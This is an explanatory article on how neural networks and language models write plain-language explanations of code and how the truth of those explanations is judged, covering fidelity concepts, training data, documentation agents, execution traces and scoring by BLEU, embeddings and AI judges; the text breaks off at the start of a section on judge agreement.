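# Neural networks that explain code in plain language, and whether their explanations are true

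## What it means to explain a program in words

A program is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. Explaining a program in words means describing in ordinary language what it does, for a reader who cannot follow the instructions or does not have time to. Programmers have long written such explanations for one another, and neural networks now write them too. Assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code describe unfamiliar code to the engineers who have to review it. A false description misleads those engineers, which slows debugging and makes the software more expensive to maintain, as Bae, Na and colleagues point out in their paper on *ReFEree* (2026), a method for checking code summaries.

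Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Python that is strict enough for a machine to translate into processor operations. Source code can also contain comments, which are notes in ordinary language that the computer skips. Many comments describe a function, a named piece of a program that takes an input and gives back a result. A comment can disagree with the code it describes, because nothing forces the two to match. In *CodeExp*, a collection of Python functions paired with their documentation, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022) cite two earlier counts. In one, 44% of the documentation of Python functions was a single short line. In the other, programmers updated the comments for fewer than one in five code changes.

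A neural network is a different kind of program. It turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, and what it computes depends on numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a function and a request to explain it in plain English, it produces words that are likely to follow.

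When a network explains code, it is easy to confuse two programs. One is the function that somebody wants to understand, and the other is the translator, the network that reads the function and writes the explanation. Readers can test the explanation without understanding how the translator works, because the explanation is about the function, and anyone can run the function to see what it does. Many methods that work on source code fail when the program to be explained is itself a trained network. Such a network's readable code is a few generic lines of multiplication and addition, and everything particular to the program is in its weights, which can number in the billions.

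### One function, four descriptions

Here is a small function in Python:

```python
def average_age(ages):
    total = 0
    for age in ages:
        if age > 17:
            total = total + age
    return total / len(ages)
```

Suppose a program starts a total at zero, goes through a list of ages in whole years, adds each age over 17 to the total, and then divides the total by the length of the whole list, including the children. For the ages 10, 20 and 30, it adds 20 and 30 and divides 50 by 3, which gives about 16.7. Four people might describe this program in four different ways.

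| Description: "It returns..." | Result this implies for 10, 20, 30 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "the average age" | 20 | false |
| "the average age of adults" | 25 | false |
| "the sum of all ages over 17, divided by the number of people" | 16.7 | true and exact |
| "a number" | any number at all | true, nearly useless |

The first description repeats the function's name. The second is arguably more misleading, because its writer evidently noticed the condition in the fourth line of the code and missed only that it doesn't apply to the division. The last two are true of any list with at least one person in it.

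### Intent and behaviour

"The average age" is a false description of what the function does, but it probably describes what somebody wanted it to do. Intent is what a program was meant to do, and behaviour is what it does when run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* sets out six levels for a computational system: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution. Intent is at the first level and behaviour at the last, and an error at any step between them can make the behaviour differ from the intent.

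A specification states precisely what a program must guarantee. An explanation can have the same wording, but the two differ in what must be corrected when the words and the program disagree. The encyclopedia follows the philosopher Raymond Turner in holding that if a system and its specification disagree, the system is at fault, whereas if a system and a model of it disagree, the model must be corrected. An explanation should be treated as a model. If "returns the average age" is a specification, then `average_age` has a bug, but if it is an explanation, the sentence is false and has to change.

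Translators tend to report intent. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) describe a function called `get_min`, which returned the first and smallest element of a heap (a list that keeps its smallest item in front). When they edited it to return the last element, the language model GPT-4 still summarized it as returning the smallest. Intent is worth reporting as long as the text marks it as intent. For a reviewer, the most helpful account of `average_age` would probably say that the name suggests an average, but the code leaves children out of the sum and counts them in the divisor.

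A learned program has no author's plan behind each line, but the network was trained for a task, and what it does can similarly be confused with that task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a simple linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions, so it described the network well. It described the real costs less well, accounting for only 67% of their variation, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

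### Nothing false, and enough to go on

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation is true of the program's behaviour. The table shows its two parts. Nothing in the explanation may be false, so the first two descriptions fail. The explanation must also contain enough to rule out programs that behave differently, and "a number" does not. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) named these parts soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, a study of how a music recommender should explain its choices. An explanation is less sound if it presents a simpler rule than the one the system uses, and less complete if it covers only some of the system's reasoning.

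For code, we can say more precisely what an explanation means by considering two sets of programs: those that fit a given description, and those that return the same results as the program being explained.

- A description is exact if these are the same programs.
- It is under-specified if the program fits, but so does some program that behaves differently. "Returns a number" fits nearly every calculation ever written.
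- It is over-specified if the program fits, but some program with identical behaviour does not. "Goes from the first age to the last, adding those over 17 to a running total, then divides by the number of people" is true of `average_age`, yet it shuts out a version that starts from the end of the list and always gets the same answer.
- It is incorrect if the program itself does not fit.

A description of a program can be over-specified and under-specified at once. For example, "uses a loop to work out a number" specifies the loop, which makes no difference to the result, but leaves out which number the program computes.

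Work on specifications has long used a similar scheme. *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations* (2013) sorts pairs of input and output into good, bad and "don't care". A specification is under-constrained if it allows a bad pair and over-constrained if it excludes a good one. The "don't care" category is useful for explanations too. For example, `average_age` tries to divide by zero and stops with an error when given an empty list. Whether an explanation should mention this depends on whether an empty list can reach the function.

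Papers in this field use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts every intended output and complete if it rejects every unintended one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses the two terms the other way round. If we treat the function's actual results as the intended ones, "returns a number" is sound but incomplete in the first usage, and complete but unsound in the second. It is safer to ask whether anything in the explanation is false, and what other behavior would fit it.

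Under-specification comes in degrees that can be measured. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible but wrong outputs, then scores a specification by the share it rejects. Suppose that for the ages 10, 20 and 30, the model proposes the wrong outputs 0, 20, 25 and 50. "Returns a number" rejects none of them. "Returns a number no greater than the average age", which is true, rejects 25 and 50. The exact description rejects all four. The score is only as good as the list of wrong outputs, though, because without 0 and 20 the second description would also get a perfect score.

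Trained graders disagree about how much detail an explanation needs, which is partly a matter of judgement. Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020), in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, scored students' descriptions of code from 0 to 6. One function printed the integers in an array, each on its own line. One grader gave a 3 to answers that left out "each on its own line", while the other gave similar answers a 6. The two agreed on that question less often than chance would predict. The team also found that answers differ in ambiguity as well as in correctness. For a function that subtracts y from every element of a vector x, "Decreases scale of vector x by y" could mean subtraction but more naturally suggests division.

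More detail also makes a description longer. *Position* (2026), which argues against letting natural language replace formal languages altogether, ranks statements on a "ladder of specification". On the rung where every relevant detail is explicit, the description is practically the same as the implementation, so the reader might as well read the code. Cui and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with a function called `make_rng`. The short summary is "Returns a random number generator." The long version lists four cases in order, the last of which uses a fixed starting value of 42 if the caller supplies none. The short summary is true, but someone writing a test for the function needs the long one.

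Bae and colleagues had three people mark the faults in 300 summaries that language models had written for 100 real functions. Of these faults, 35% were wrong descriptions of what the code does, as "the average age of adults" would be for `average_age`. Another 33% were added context that the code doesn't support, such as a remark that `average_age` serves a census office. Wrong types (a "whole number" where the function returns 16.7) made up 15%, and wrong names 14%. Added context is hard to check against the code because no line contradicts it.

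### Plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind a model's output. The paper is about explanations of neural networks, and its worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it. The distinction also applies to explanations of code. "The average age" is the most plausible of the four descriptions because it is short and matches the name. The exact description is odd enough that a reader may suspect its writer misread the function.

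Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. This argument is strong for learned programs but weaker for source code, where a programmer can work through three ages on paper and catch the error. But that takes the effort the explanation was supposed to save, and a rater who skips it is only rating plausibility. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

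They also object to treating faithfulness as yes or no. An explanation of a network is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which it fails. They would rather grade how faithful an explanation is, either by model and task or by region of the input. `average_age` shows why grading by region is useful. "The average age" is correct for every list with nobody aged 1 to 17, so it would always be right for the staff of a bank but badly wrong in a school. A short function, unlike a large network, can be described exactly, so we can expect an exact explanation of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still have no agreed measure for networks and rely on different proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

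### Levels of description

The same function can have several kinds of true description. Teachers who set "explain in plain English" exercises distinguish answers that go line by line from answers that give the purpose of the whole. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a function that adds up the positive numbers in an array. One sample answer goes line by line: set x to zero, loop from zero up to the length, add the value if it is bigger than zero, return x. A purpose-level answer would be "it sums the positive values." Specifications add another kind of description, the guarantee, which holds on every run without fully describing what the function does. For example, "The result is never greater than the average age" is a guarantee about `average_age`.

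An explanation's fidelity has to be judged at the level of detail it is meant to give, because each level can go wrong in its own way. A line-by-line account has to be right about every line. In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022), four researchers checked 20 explanations by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and marked a line wrong if it had "less than or equal to x" where the code checked "less than x". Such a small difference can change the result. If the exact description of `average_age` said "17 and over" instead of "over 17", a reader would predict 17 for a list containing only one 17-year-old, while the function returns 0.

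A claim about a program's purpose must hold for its results on all inputs, so someone can describe each line correctly and still get the purpose wrong. For example, an explanation could describe every line of `average_age` correctly and then end with the false statement "so it returns the average age". It would score well on a count of true sentences, even though most readers will remember the false one. A statement of purpose can also be too vague. In *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) asked students to name a function that counts the strings of a given length. The name "count_strings" gives the right action but leaves out the condition.

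A guarantee, by contrast, can leave out much of what the program does, but a single counterexample makes it false. "Never greater than the average age" is a poor summary of `average_age` but a good guarantee. "Returns a number" is not even a valid guarantee if the list can be empty.

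## How neural networks learn to describe code

Of the four descriptions of `average_age`, a trained translator is most likely to produce "the average age", the shortest false one. Translators learn by imitating programmers' comments, and nobody runs the code during training. The methods from before 2025 are now outdated, but today's language models still learn by predicting the next word in the same kind of data.

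### Hand-written templates

The earliest tools for describing code did not learn. In 2010 Sridhara and colleagues built one that wrote short summaries of methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code called a class). According to *A Neural Model for Generating Natural Language Summaries of Program Subroutines* (LeClair, Jiang and McMillan, 2019), such tools identified the parts of speech of the words in the code's names and fitted those words into sentence templates. For example, a call to `removeItem` supplies a verb and an object, and the template "[verb] the [object]" turns them into "remove the item". The output is predictable, but someone has to write a template for every kind of sentence in advance, and a misleading name produces a misleading summary.

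### Learning from pairs of code and comments

In *Summarizing Source Code using a Neural Attention Model*, Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2016) replaced the templates with a network trained on examples. The network, CODE-NN, describes snippets of C# and database queries, and they present it as the first approach to rely on data alone. Networks of this type borrow their design from machine translation, treating the comment as a translation of the code. An encoder turns the code into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses them to write the comment one word at a time. Early encoders had to fit the whole input into a single list. With attention, the encoder keeps a list for every position in the code, and the decoder weights the positions afresh for each word, so one word can depend mostly on `ages` and another on the division sign.

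Training breaks each comment into small exercises, as LeClair and colleagues show with a sentence in English and French. If the developer's comment on `average_age` was "returns the average age", the network gets four exercises:

- from the code alone, predict "returns"
- from the code and "returns", predict "the"
- from the code and "returns the", predict "average"
- from the code and "returns the average", predict "age"

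The network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and its score for the comment is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the developer's actual words:

```
log p(comment | code) = log p(word 1 | code)
                      + log p(word 2 | code, word 1)
                      + ...
                      + log p(last word | code, all earlier words)
```

Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as high as possible over all the pairs in the data. A term is zero if the network assigned the right word a probability of 1, and it becomes very negative as that probability approaches zero.

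For example, suppose the data contain 100 functions that the network cannot tell apart from `average_age`. After "returns the", 90 of the developers wrote "average" and 10 wrote "sum". The terms for this word add up to 90 log p(average) + 10 log p(sum), which is highest when the network gives "average" a probability of 0.9 and "sum" 0.1. The total is then about −33, using natural logarithms. A network that gave "average" 0.1 and "sum" 0.9 would score about −208, even though "sum" is the word that begins the true description.

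The formula does not depend on what the function returns. Imitation still produces true descriptions of most code, because most comments are roughly true. It fails on functions that appear to do one thing but do another, which are the ones readers most need explained. Mistakes can also build on each other. In use, the network has no developer's comment to follow, so it continues from its own earlier words. If it wrongly writes "average", the rest of the sentence has to fit that word.

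### Reading the syntax tree

A syntax tree shows which parts of a program sit inside which others, a structure that a plain sequence of words leaves implicit. In the tree for `average_age`, the condition on age is inside the loop, and the line that divides and returns the result is outside it. A network given the tree therefore has direct evidence against the description "the average age of adults", which wrongly applies the condition to the division.

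One network of the period, code2seq, represented a function by paths that run through the tree from one leaf to another. LeClair and colleagues gave their network two encoders, one for the words in the code and one for the tree, with separate attention for each. On ordinary Java methods, it did about as well as a good network without the tree. But the two made different errors, and combining them beat the nearest earlier method by 8% on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human comment. When the team removed all the words and left only the tree, their network scored 9.5 and the earlier methods scored 0. The tree therefore carries some information, but the network still learned to use it to predict developers' comments.

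### Where the comments come from

Collecting training data is mostly automatic. A program downloads public code, splits it into functions, and pairs each function with its comment. In Python this comment is usually a docstring, which is text at the top of the function. LeClair and colleagues started with 51 million Java methods. About 10% had any summary, and 4% had one that passed basic quality checks, which left around 2.1 million pairs.

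LeClair and colleagues also kept all the methods of a project together, in either the training data or the test data. An earlier team had split the data at random, so a network could be trained on some methods from a project and tested on closely related ones. The earlier team reported much higher scores, but LeClair and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

Networks learn some bad habits even from a well-kept collection. Developers often write comments to record what they intended, and a comment may only repeat the function's name. Comments also become outdated. For example, `average_age` may once have had no condition on age, so "returns the average age" was true until somebody added a condition and didn't update the comment. A program that collects data would treat the pair as normal, and training rewards the network for reproducing the outdated comment.

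Cui and colleagues tried to improve the data for *CodeExp* by filtering it. They hired people to score 13,186 pairs of Python functions and docstrings from an older collection. Each pair received up to three scores from 0 to 3:

- whether the docstring describes the main logic
- whether it covers the branches, such as the two sides of an if/else
- whether the types it gives for inputs and results match the code

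Of about 11,900 functions with branches, 6,300 had docstrings that described none of the branches. The team then trained a small language model to predict the first two scores and applied it to 2.3 million raw pairs from GitHub, after removing functions that were too short, too long or too simple. `average_age`, with one loop and one condition, would have been too simple. The filter kept about 158,000 pairs.

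Human raters scored one network's explanations higher when it was trained on the smaller, refined set than on the raw pairs. Its score for describing the main logic rose from 2.59 to 3.49 out of 4, close to the 3.62 given to the developers' own docstrings. For covering the branches, the refined network scored 3.06, slightly above the developers' 2.99. But the filter selects for docstrings that describe logic and branches, and nobody ran the functions to check whether the docstrings were true, so a detailed but outdated docstring could easily pass.

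### Pretrained models and prompts

The network in that comparison was CodeT5, which had already learned from a large amount of code before it was trained on pairs from *CodeExp*. In this first stage, called pretraining, CodeBERT (2020) and CodeT5 (2021) learned to restore missing pieces of code and text, which requires no human scoring and little selection of the data. A second, shorter stage then trained them on a particular task. Both models are transformers, networks that use attention to relate all positions in a text to one another. CodeT5 has an encoder and a decoder, but CodeBERT has only an encoder, so it needs an added decoder to write summaries.

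The second stage largely determined the level of description. A version of CodeT5 trained on short summaries scored 0.2 on BLEU against the long docstrings in *CodeExp*. Training it on the raw pairs and then the refined pairs raised the score to 9.9. Anyone who wanted a different kind of explanation had to gather thousands of examples and train the network again.

Large language models made this unnecessary. Their weights stay fixed, and the user changes the output by changing the prompt, the text that the model receives. Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, reviewed 29 studies and found four main styles:

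| Style | What the prompt contains besides the code |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | an instruction only |
| Few-shot | an instruction and some examples of code with good summaries |
| Retrieval-augmented | related code or documentation that a search has found |
| Chain-of-thought | a request to reason step by step before summarizing |

Examples from the same project help a model pick up local vocabulary. Step-by-step reasoning helps with nested loops and conditions but makes the output wordy for simple functions. In *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling*, Radosky and Polasek (2026) reviewed 57 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that plain instructions, or models that take no prompt, were the most popular. That preference may be reasonable, since a systematic comparison of five prompting techniques, which Petrachini, de França and Araújo (2026) cite in *Context Matters*,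 found that the elaborate ones did not consistently beat a plain instruction.

### Documenting whole repositories

A function rarely makes complete sense on its own, and a repository, the full collection of files in a software project, is often too large to fit in one prompt. The tools of 2025 and 2026 divide the work among agents, which are language models that can call other programs, such as a code search, and act on the results. Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025), in *DocAgent*, describe a system from Meta that works as follows:

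1. A conventional program finds every function, method and class and records which ones depend on which.
2. It sorts them so that each comes after everything it depends on. If several depend on one another in a circle, it treats them as one unit.
3. For each piece of code, a "reader" agent lists the information it lacks, and a "searcher" fetches this from the repository or from outside sources.
4. A "writer" drafts the documentation, and a "verifier" either approves it or sends it back.

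When the writer gets to a function, everything that function calls already has a description, so the prompt can stay short. Yang and colleagues tested the system without this order and concluded that the order is vital. To measure truthfulness, they count how many of the functions, classes and other parts mentioned in the documentation exist in the repository. This helps catch invented names, but documentation can mention only real functions and still describe all of them wrongly.

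The order also lets errors spread. Suppose a function `ticket_price` calls `average_age`, which the tool has wrongly described as returning the average age. If the writer relies on that description, it will repeat the mistake when describing `ticket_price`. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed language models' understanding of code, but missing documentation did not necessarily harm it. It may therefore be safer to leave a doubtful function undescribed until someone has checked it.

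In *Remember Your Trace*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to look for contradictions in the output of existing repository tools. When one piece of code depended on another, the judge found that the documents describing them contradicted each other in 13% of cases, on average across the tools. The team's system, MemDocAgent, uses a single agent with a shared memory of everything it has written. It splits each draft into claims and compares them with stored documents on related code, using only documents that scored well on earlier checks. This reduced contradictions by about three quarters. However, two documents can agree and both be wrong, for example if both call `average_age` an average when it isn't one.

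*CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that documents whole repositories. The system first divides a repository into modules, or groups of related code, and splits any module that is too complex for one agent. It then documents the smallest modules and uses those texts to build overviews of the larger ones. AI judges checked the results against lists of topics from each project's official documentation. CodeWiki covered 68.8% on average, against 64.1% for DeepWiki, a commercial tool. It did far better than DeepWiki on a TypeScript project (83.0% against 64.5%) but slightly worse on the two projects in C and C++. These scores measure whether topics are adequately covered, and they depend on what the official documentation includes.

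### How much context to supply

Anyone using a model to explain code today first has to decide what to show it. Petrachini and colleagues compared several options on 6,932 Python methods. They removed each method's docstring and had three low-cost models write a new one from the method alone, its class or the whole file. They tested the class and the file both with and without the documentation of the neighbouring code.

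Showing the models extra code without the neighbouring documentation made little difference to how closely the new docstrings resembled the developers'. The effect size stayed below 0.1 for two models and reached 0.15 for the third, Gemini 3 Flash, where 0.1 is a weak effect and 0.3 a medium one. With the documentation included, the effect for Gemini was between 0.31 and 0.36, and the other two models also improved, though less. Showing the class worked at least as well as showing the whole file.

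Some of this gain is only style. An AI judge that compared the docstrings with the code also favoured those written with neighbouring documentation, but the effect was weak even for Gemini, and the team suspects that Gemini mainly picked up the project's way of writing. Context can also supply facts. One method in the study guesses the text encoding of a web page. When a model saw the neighbouring documentation, it correctly added that the program uses this guess only when no encoding is set, which is visible only elsewhere in the file. Without the documentation, the model instead added advice about memory use that nothing in the method supported.

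Instead of showing a model all the nearby code, a tool can pick out the functions that call the one in question and those that it calls. CodeDoc, the tool presented in *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), does this and also puts written quality criteria in the prompt. Its documentation scored 3.72 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.87 for a model that saw the whole file but no criteria, and CodeDoc used about a tenth as much text per function. The score fell by 0.28 when the team removed the callers and callees and by 0.40 when they removed the criteria, so clear instructions mattered more than the choice of context.

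The scores come from an AI judge that used the same criteria. It was told to consider only the documentation and the criterion, which makes false statements about the code hard to catch. But three graduate students who rated a sample without knowing which tool wrote what also preferred CodeDoc to an older tool, by a similar margin.

For `average_age`, the most helpful context would be its callers. They could show whether the list ever includes children, which affects whether the odd division matters, and whether the list can be empty, which would cause an error. But automatic tools don't find every caller. In samples from three Python projects of different sizes, CodeDoc's analysis found only 72% of the links that existed, though an average of 89% of the links it reported were correct. Functions with at least one missing link got worse documentation, scoring 3.51 against 3.82 for the others.

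The best way to summarize larger units of code depends on their size. In a study that Farjana and colleagues describe, a model summarized single files most accurately when it was shown the full code. It produced the best summaries of modules by first summarizing each file and then combining those summaries.

### How long, and at what level

Language models write much longer descriptions of code than developers do. In the study by Petrachini and colleagues, the typical generated docstring had 586 characters and the typical human one had 94. Phillips, Hall and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* that human summaries of Java methods averaged 9 words, while those from four small open models averaged about 27. When they asked the models for about nine words, the models' average fell to 13 and their summaries became more similar to the human ones.

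"Sums ages over 17, then divides by list length" describes `average_age` exactly in nine words. Nine words would not be enough for `make_rng`, which has four separate cases, so a fixed length makes little sense across a whole project. It is better to ask for the content the reader needs. A reviewer might want the result, every condition that changes it, and any input that causes an error, while a newcomer to the project might want one sentence on the function's purpose.

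Standard headings help, but a description can have all the required ones and still leave out an error. DocAgent's writer fills in sections for inputs, results and errors, and an automatic check determines from the code which sections a function needs. It requires an errors section only if the code has a line that deliberately raises an error. `average_age` has no such line, so its description could pass without mentioning the empty list.

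Examples affect length and wording too. Phillips and colleagues' prompts included a draft summary from a small network trained only on code and comments. When they labelled the draft as an example, most of the models produced summaries closer to the human ones. We would expect this from a draft that imitates human comments, and the result doesn't show that the summaries became more accurate.

### One pass or several

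Most of the newer tools check a draft and revise it, but the benefit depends on what they check. DocAgent's verifier checks how informative, detailed and complete a draft is. "Returns the average age of everyone in the list, as a decimal number" might do well on all three. CodeDoc revises once, using a judge's comments, but Han and colleagues did not measure what this step adds. Phillips and colleagues found that three out of four models scored lower when asked to improve the small network's draft than when given it only as an example.

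MemDocAgent provides the best evidence that checking helps. About 64% of its documents on individual functions and classes passed at the first attempt, 24% at the second and 11% at the third. Without the comparison against related documents, a combined score for truth and relevance fell from 0.92 to 0.78. However, removing the shared memory or the agent's reasoning step caused almost the same drop, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from checking alone. A second pass probably helps most when it adds something the first lacked, such as another document, a missing caller or a test result.

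### Results from running or analysing the code

The most direct new information comes from running the program. An execution trace records the values of the variables at each step. For the ages 10, 20 and 30, the total in `average_age` goes from 0 to 20 to 50, and the function returns about 16.7. The correct average is 20, so a model with this trace in its prompt has evidence that the function does not compute the average age.

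Older models could not reliably predict such records. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) reports that only 15% of the traces GPT-4 predicted for a set of short programs were exactly right. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) found that models were also poor at working out which functions call which and how data moves through a program. Current models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of what they can do. But running a small function takes almost no time and gives a certain answer, so there is rarely a reason to have a model predict the result.

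Two recent systems turn traces into plain language. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) prompts a model to give the specific values at each step and not to rely on names, since a bug may make the code behave differently from what the names suggest. The model must also state the final output in a form that a program can check. *Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) gives a bug-fixing agent an outline of what happened during a run, partly to correct the agent's assumptions about its own tests. Both systems are designed to make models better at coding, and neither paper measures whether traces make explanations for people more accurate. They probably would if the inputs are well chosen. With the ages 20, 30 and 40, `average_age` returns 30, which is the true average, so the trace would support the false description. A good set of inputs makes each condition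 true at least once and false at least once.

Running the code can also help check an explanation after it is written. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) has a language model write tests based on a comment and then runs them on the code. For the comment "returns the average age", the model could write a test that expects 20 for the ages 10, 20 and 30. If the code returns something else, the test fails, and the developer can see which claim is wrong. Some tests fail for other reasons, such as a faulty setup or a check for something the comment never mentioned, so a person still has to look at the failures.

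## Scoring an explanation against a human's text or an AI judge

Running the code is the most direct way to check an explanation, but researchers don't do this in most published comparisons of networks that explain code. They usually compare the explanation with a human-written description of the same code, called a reference summary, or have a language model grade the explanation.

### Counting shared words

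The most common score is BLEU, which researchers in machine translation introduced in 2002 to compare a computer's translation of a sentence with a person's. Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, describe how it works. BLEU counts the runs of words that two texts share. For runs of n words, the formula is:

```
BLEU_n = runs of n words in the explanation that also occur in the reference
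         / all runs of n words in the explanation
```

A repeated run counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so writing "the" seven times does not raise the score. The overall score is usually the fourth root of the product of four fractions, one each for runs of one, two, three and four words. Explanations shorter than the reference lose some of their score. Many papers then multiply the score by 100.

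Suppose the reference is "returns the largest value in the list", and two translators describe the function differently:

| | "returns the smallest value in the list" | "finds the maximum of an array" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 6 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Runs of two | 4 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Runs of three | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BLEU out of 100 | 49 | 0 |
| True of the function | no | yes |

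The true description shares only the word "the" with the reference. BLEU treats all wrong words alike. Haque and colleagues point out that replacing "delete" with "remove" lowers the score as much as replacing it with "add", even though only "add" reverses the meaning.

When the reference is false, a false explanation can score higher than a true one. If the developer's comment on `average_age` is "returns the average age", a translator that repeats it scores 100. The accurate explanation, "Returns the sum of all ages over 17 divided by the number of people", shares only 2 of its 14 words with that comment.

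BLEU also has many versions. One that counts only single words would change the scores in the table from 49 and 0 to 86 and 17. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested five networks on three datasets and warned that ignoring the differences between versions could undermine published results. They found a bug in a widely used package for calculating BLEU. Two papers' scores are therefore comparable only if both used the same version on the same data, prepared in the same way.

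### Giving credit for synonyms

Newer scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or sentences. Texts used in similar ways tend to get similar lists. SentenceBERT produces one list for a whole sentence, so a score can measure how close two sentences' lists are. BERTScore uses a list for each word and matches each word to the one with the closest list in the other text.

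An embedding score solves the problem with synonyms because it can give partial credit for a word with a similar meaning, such as "maximum" in place of "largest". Haque and colleagues give the example of "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event", which share only the word "the" but mean nearly the same thing. Here the score can give partial credit for "exits".

Opposites remain a problem. "Largest" and "smallest" appear in much the same kinds of sentence, so their lists may be similar, and the false description in the table would probably keep a high score. Embeddings also don't help when the reference is wrong, because "Returns the average age" still gets full marks if the developer wrote the same thing.

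### Comparing the scores with people's ratings

In 2021 Roy and colleagues tested whether such scores match programmers' judgments. They had 226 developers rate 2,292 summaries of Java methods from 1 to 5 for conciseness, fluency and content adequacy (how well a summary covers the information in the code). According to Haque and colleagues, the study showed that a small improvement in a score does not necessarily mean better human ratings.

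The developers' ratings were noisy. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) later examined them in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* and found that agreement on content adequacy was only about 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With so much disagreement, a small improvement could easily go unnoticed.

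Haque and colleagues paid 30 professional Java programmers to rate summaries of 210 methods, at about a minute per method. The programmers first saw either the developer's summary or one from an older neural network, and rated its accuracy, completeness and conciseness. They then saw the other summary and rated how similar the two were. SentenceBERT's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with these similarity ratings, compared with 0.72 for BLEU. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by score gave the same order as ranking them by the programmers' ratings.

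SentenceBERT is therefore better at measuring similarity to the reference, but the programmers rated the references, which developers had written, as less accurate than the network's summaries. On a scale from 1 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the developers' summaries averaged 3.05 and the network's 2.64. For a method named `buildSpatialQueryString`, the network wrote "build a query from the given string", which does little more than repeat the name, and got 1.5. The developer's summary also named the plugin whose syntax the query uses, and got 2.5. The programmers may have marked it down because they couldn't confirm the extra detail from the method alone.

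### Asking a language model for a grade

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It doesn't need a reference. Its prompt contains the function, the explanation, a list of criteria and a scale, and it returns grades, often with reasons. Because the judge has the code, it could detect the odd division in `average_age`, depending on the model and the prompt's instructions. Crupi and colleagues asked for grades on content adequacy, conciseness and fluency, none of which directly measures whether every statement is true.

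In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to grade summaries that 26 models wrote of functions in ten programming languages. GPT-5 scored highest, at 98.4%, and the developers' own docstrings scored 44.6%.

These percentages are average grades, not shares of correct summaries. GPT-4o graded each summary from 1 to 5, and the team multiplied the grades by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20%. GPT-5's summaries averaged 4.92 out of 5 and the developers' averaged 2.23.

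Part of the gap comes from how the team prepared the texts. They kept only the first sentence of each docstring, and developers often leave conditions and errors for later sentences. They cut the models' answers the same way. As a result, o3-mini scored 23.0% on Python but at least 82.9% on every other language, apparently because its first sentence in Python was often not the summary. Formatting can therefore shift a score by about 60 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and the developers.

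The gap probably reflects a real difference in how much the summaries cover. When Crupi and colleagues had people rate the content adequacy of summaries of long Java functions, GPT-4-turbo's summaries averaged 4.68 out of 5 and the developers' averaged 2.97. Models write out what the code contains, while a developer may write a short note for colleagues who already know the project.

But the gap can't show that models understand the code better than the developers who wrote it. Every model beat the developers' docstrings, including the small LLaMA-3.1-8B, which scored 64.2% for its summaries but solved only 31.8% of *TREAT*'s programming problems. A grade near 5 also doesn't show that a summary is true. A model can write a summary that reads well yet misses a small change in the code, as GPT-4 did with the edited `get_min`.

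The ranking also depends on what the judge grades. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade how closely each model's comments on code changes matched a human reviewer's. GPT-5 came last on that task, with 26.9%.

### Whether judges agree with people

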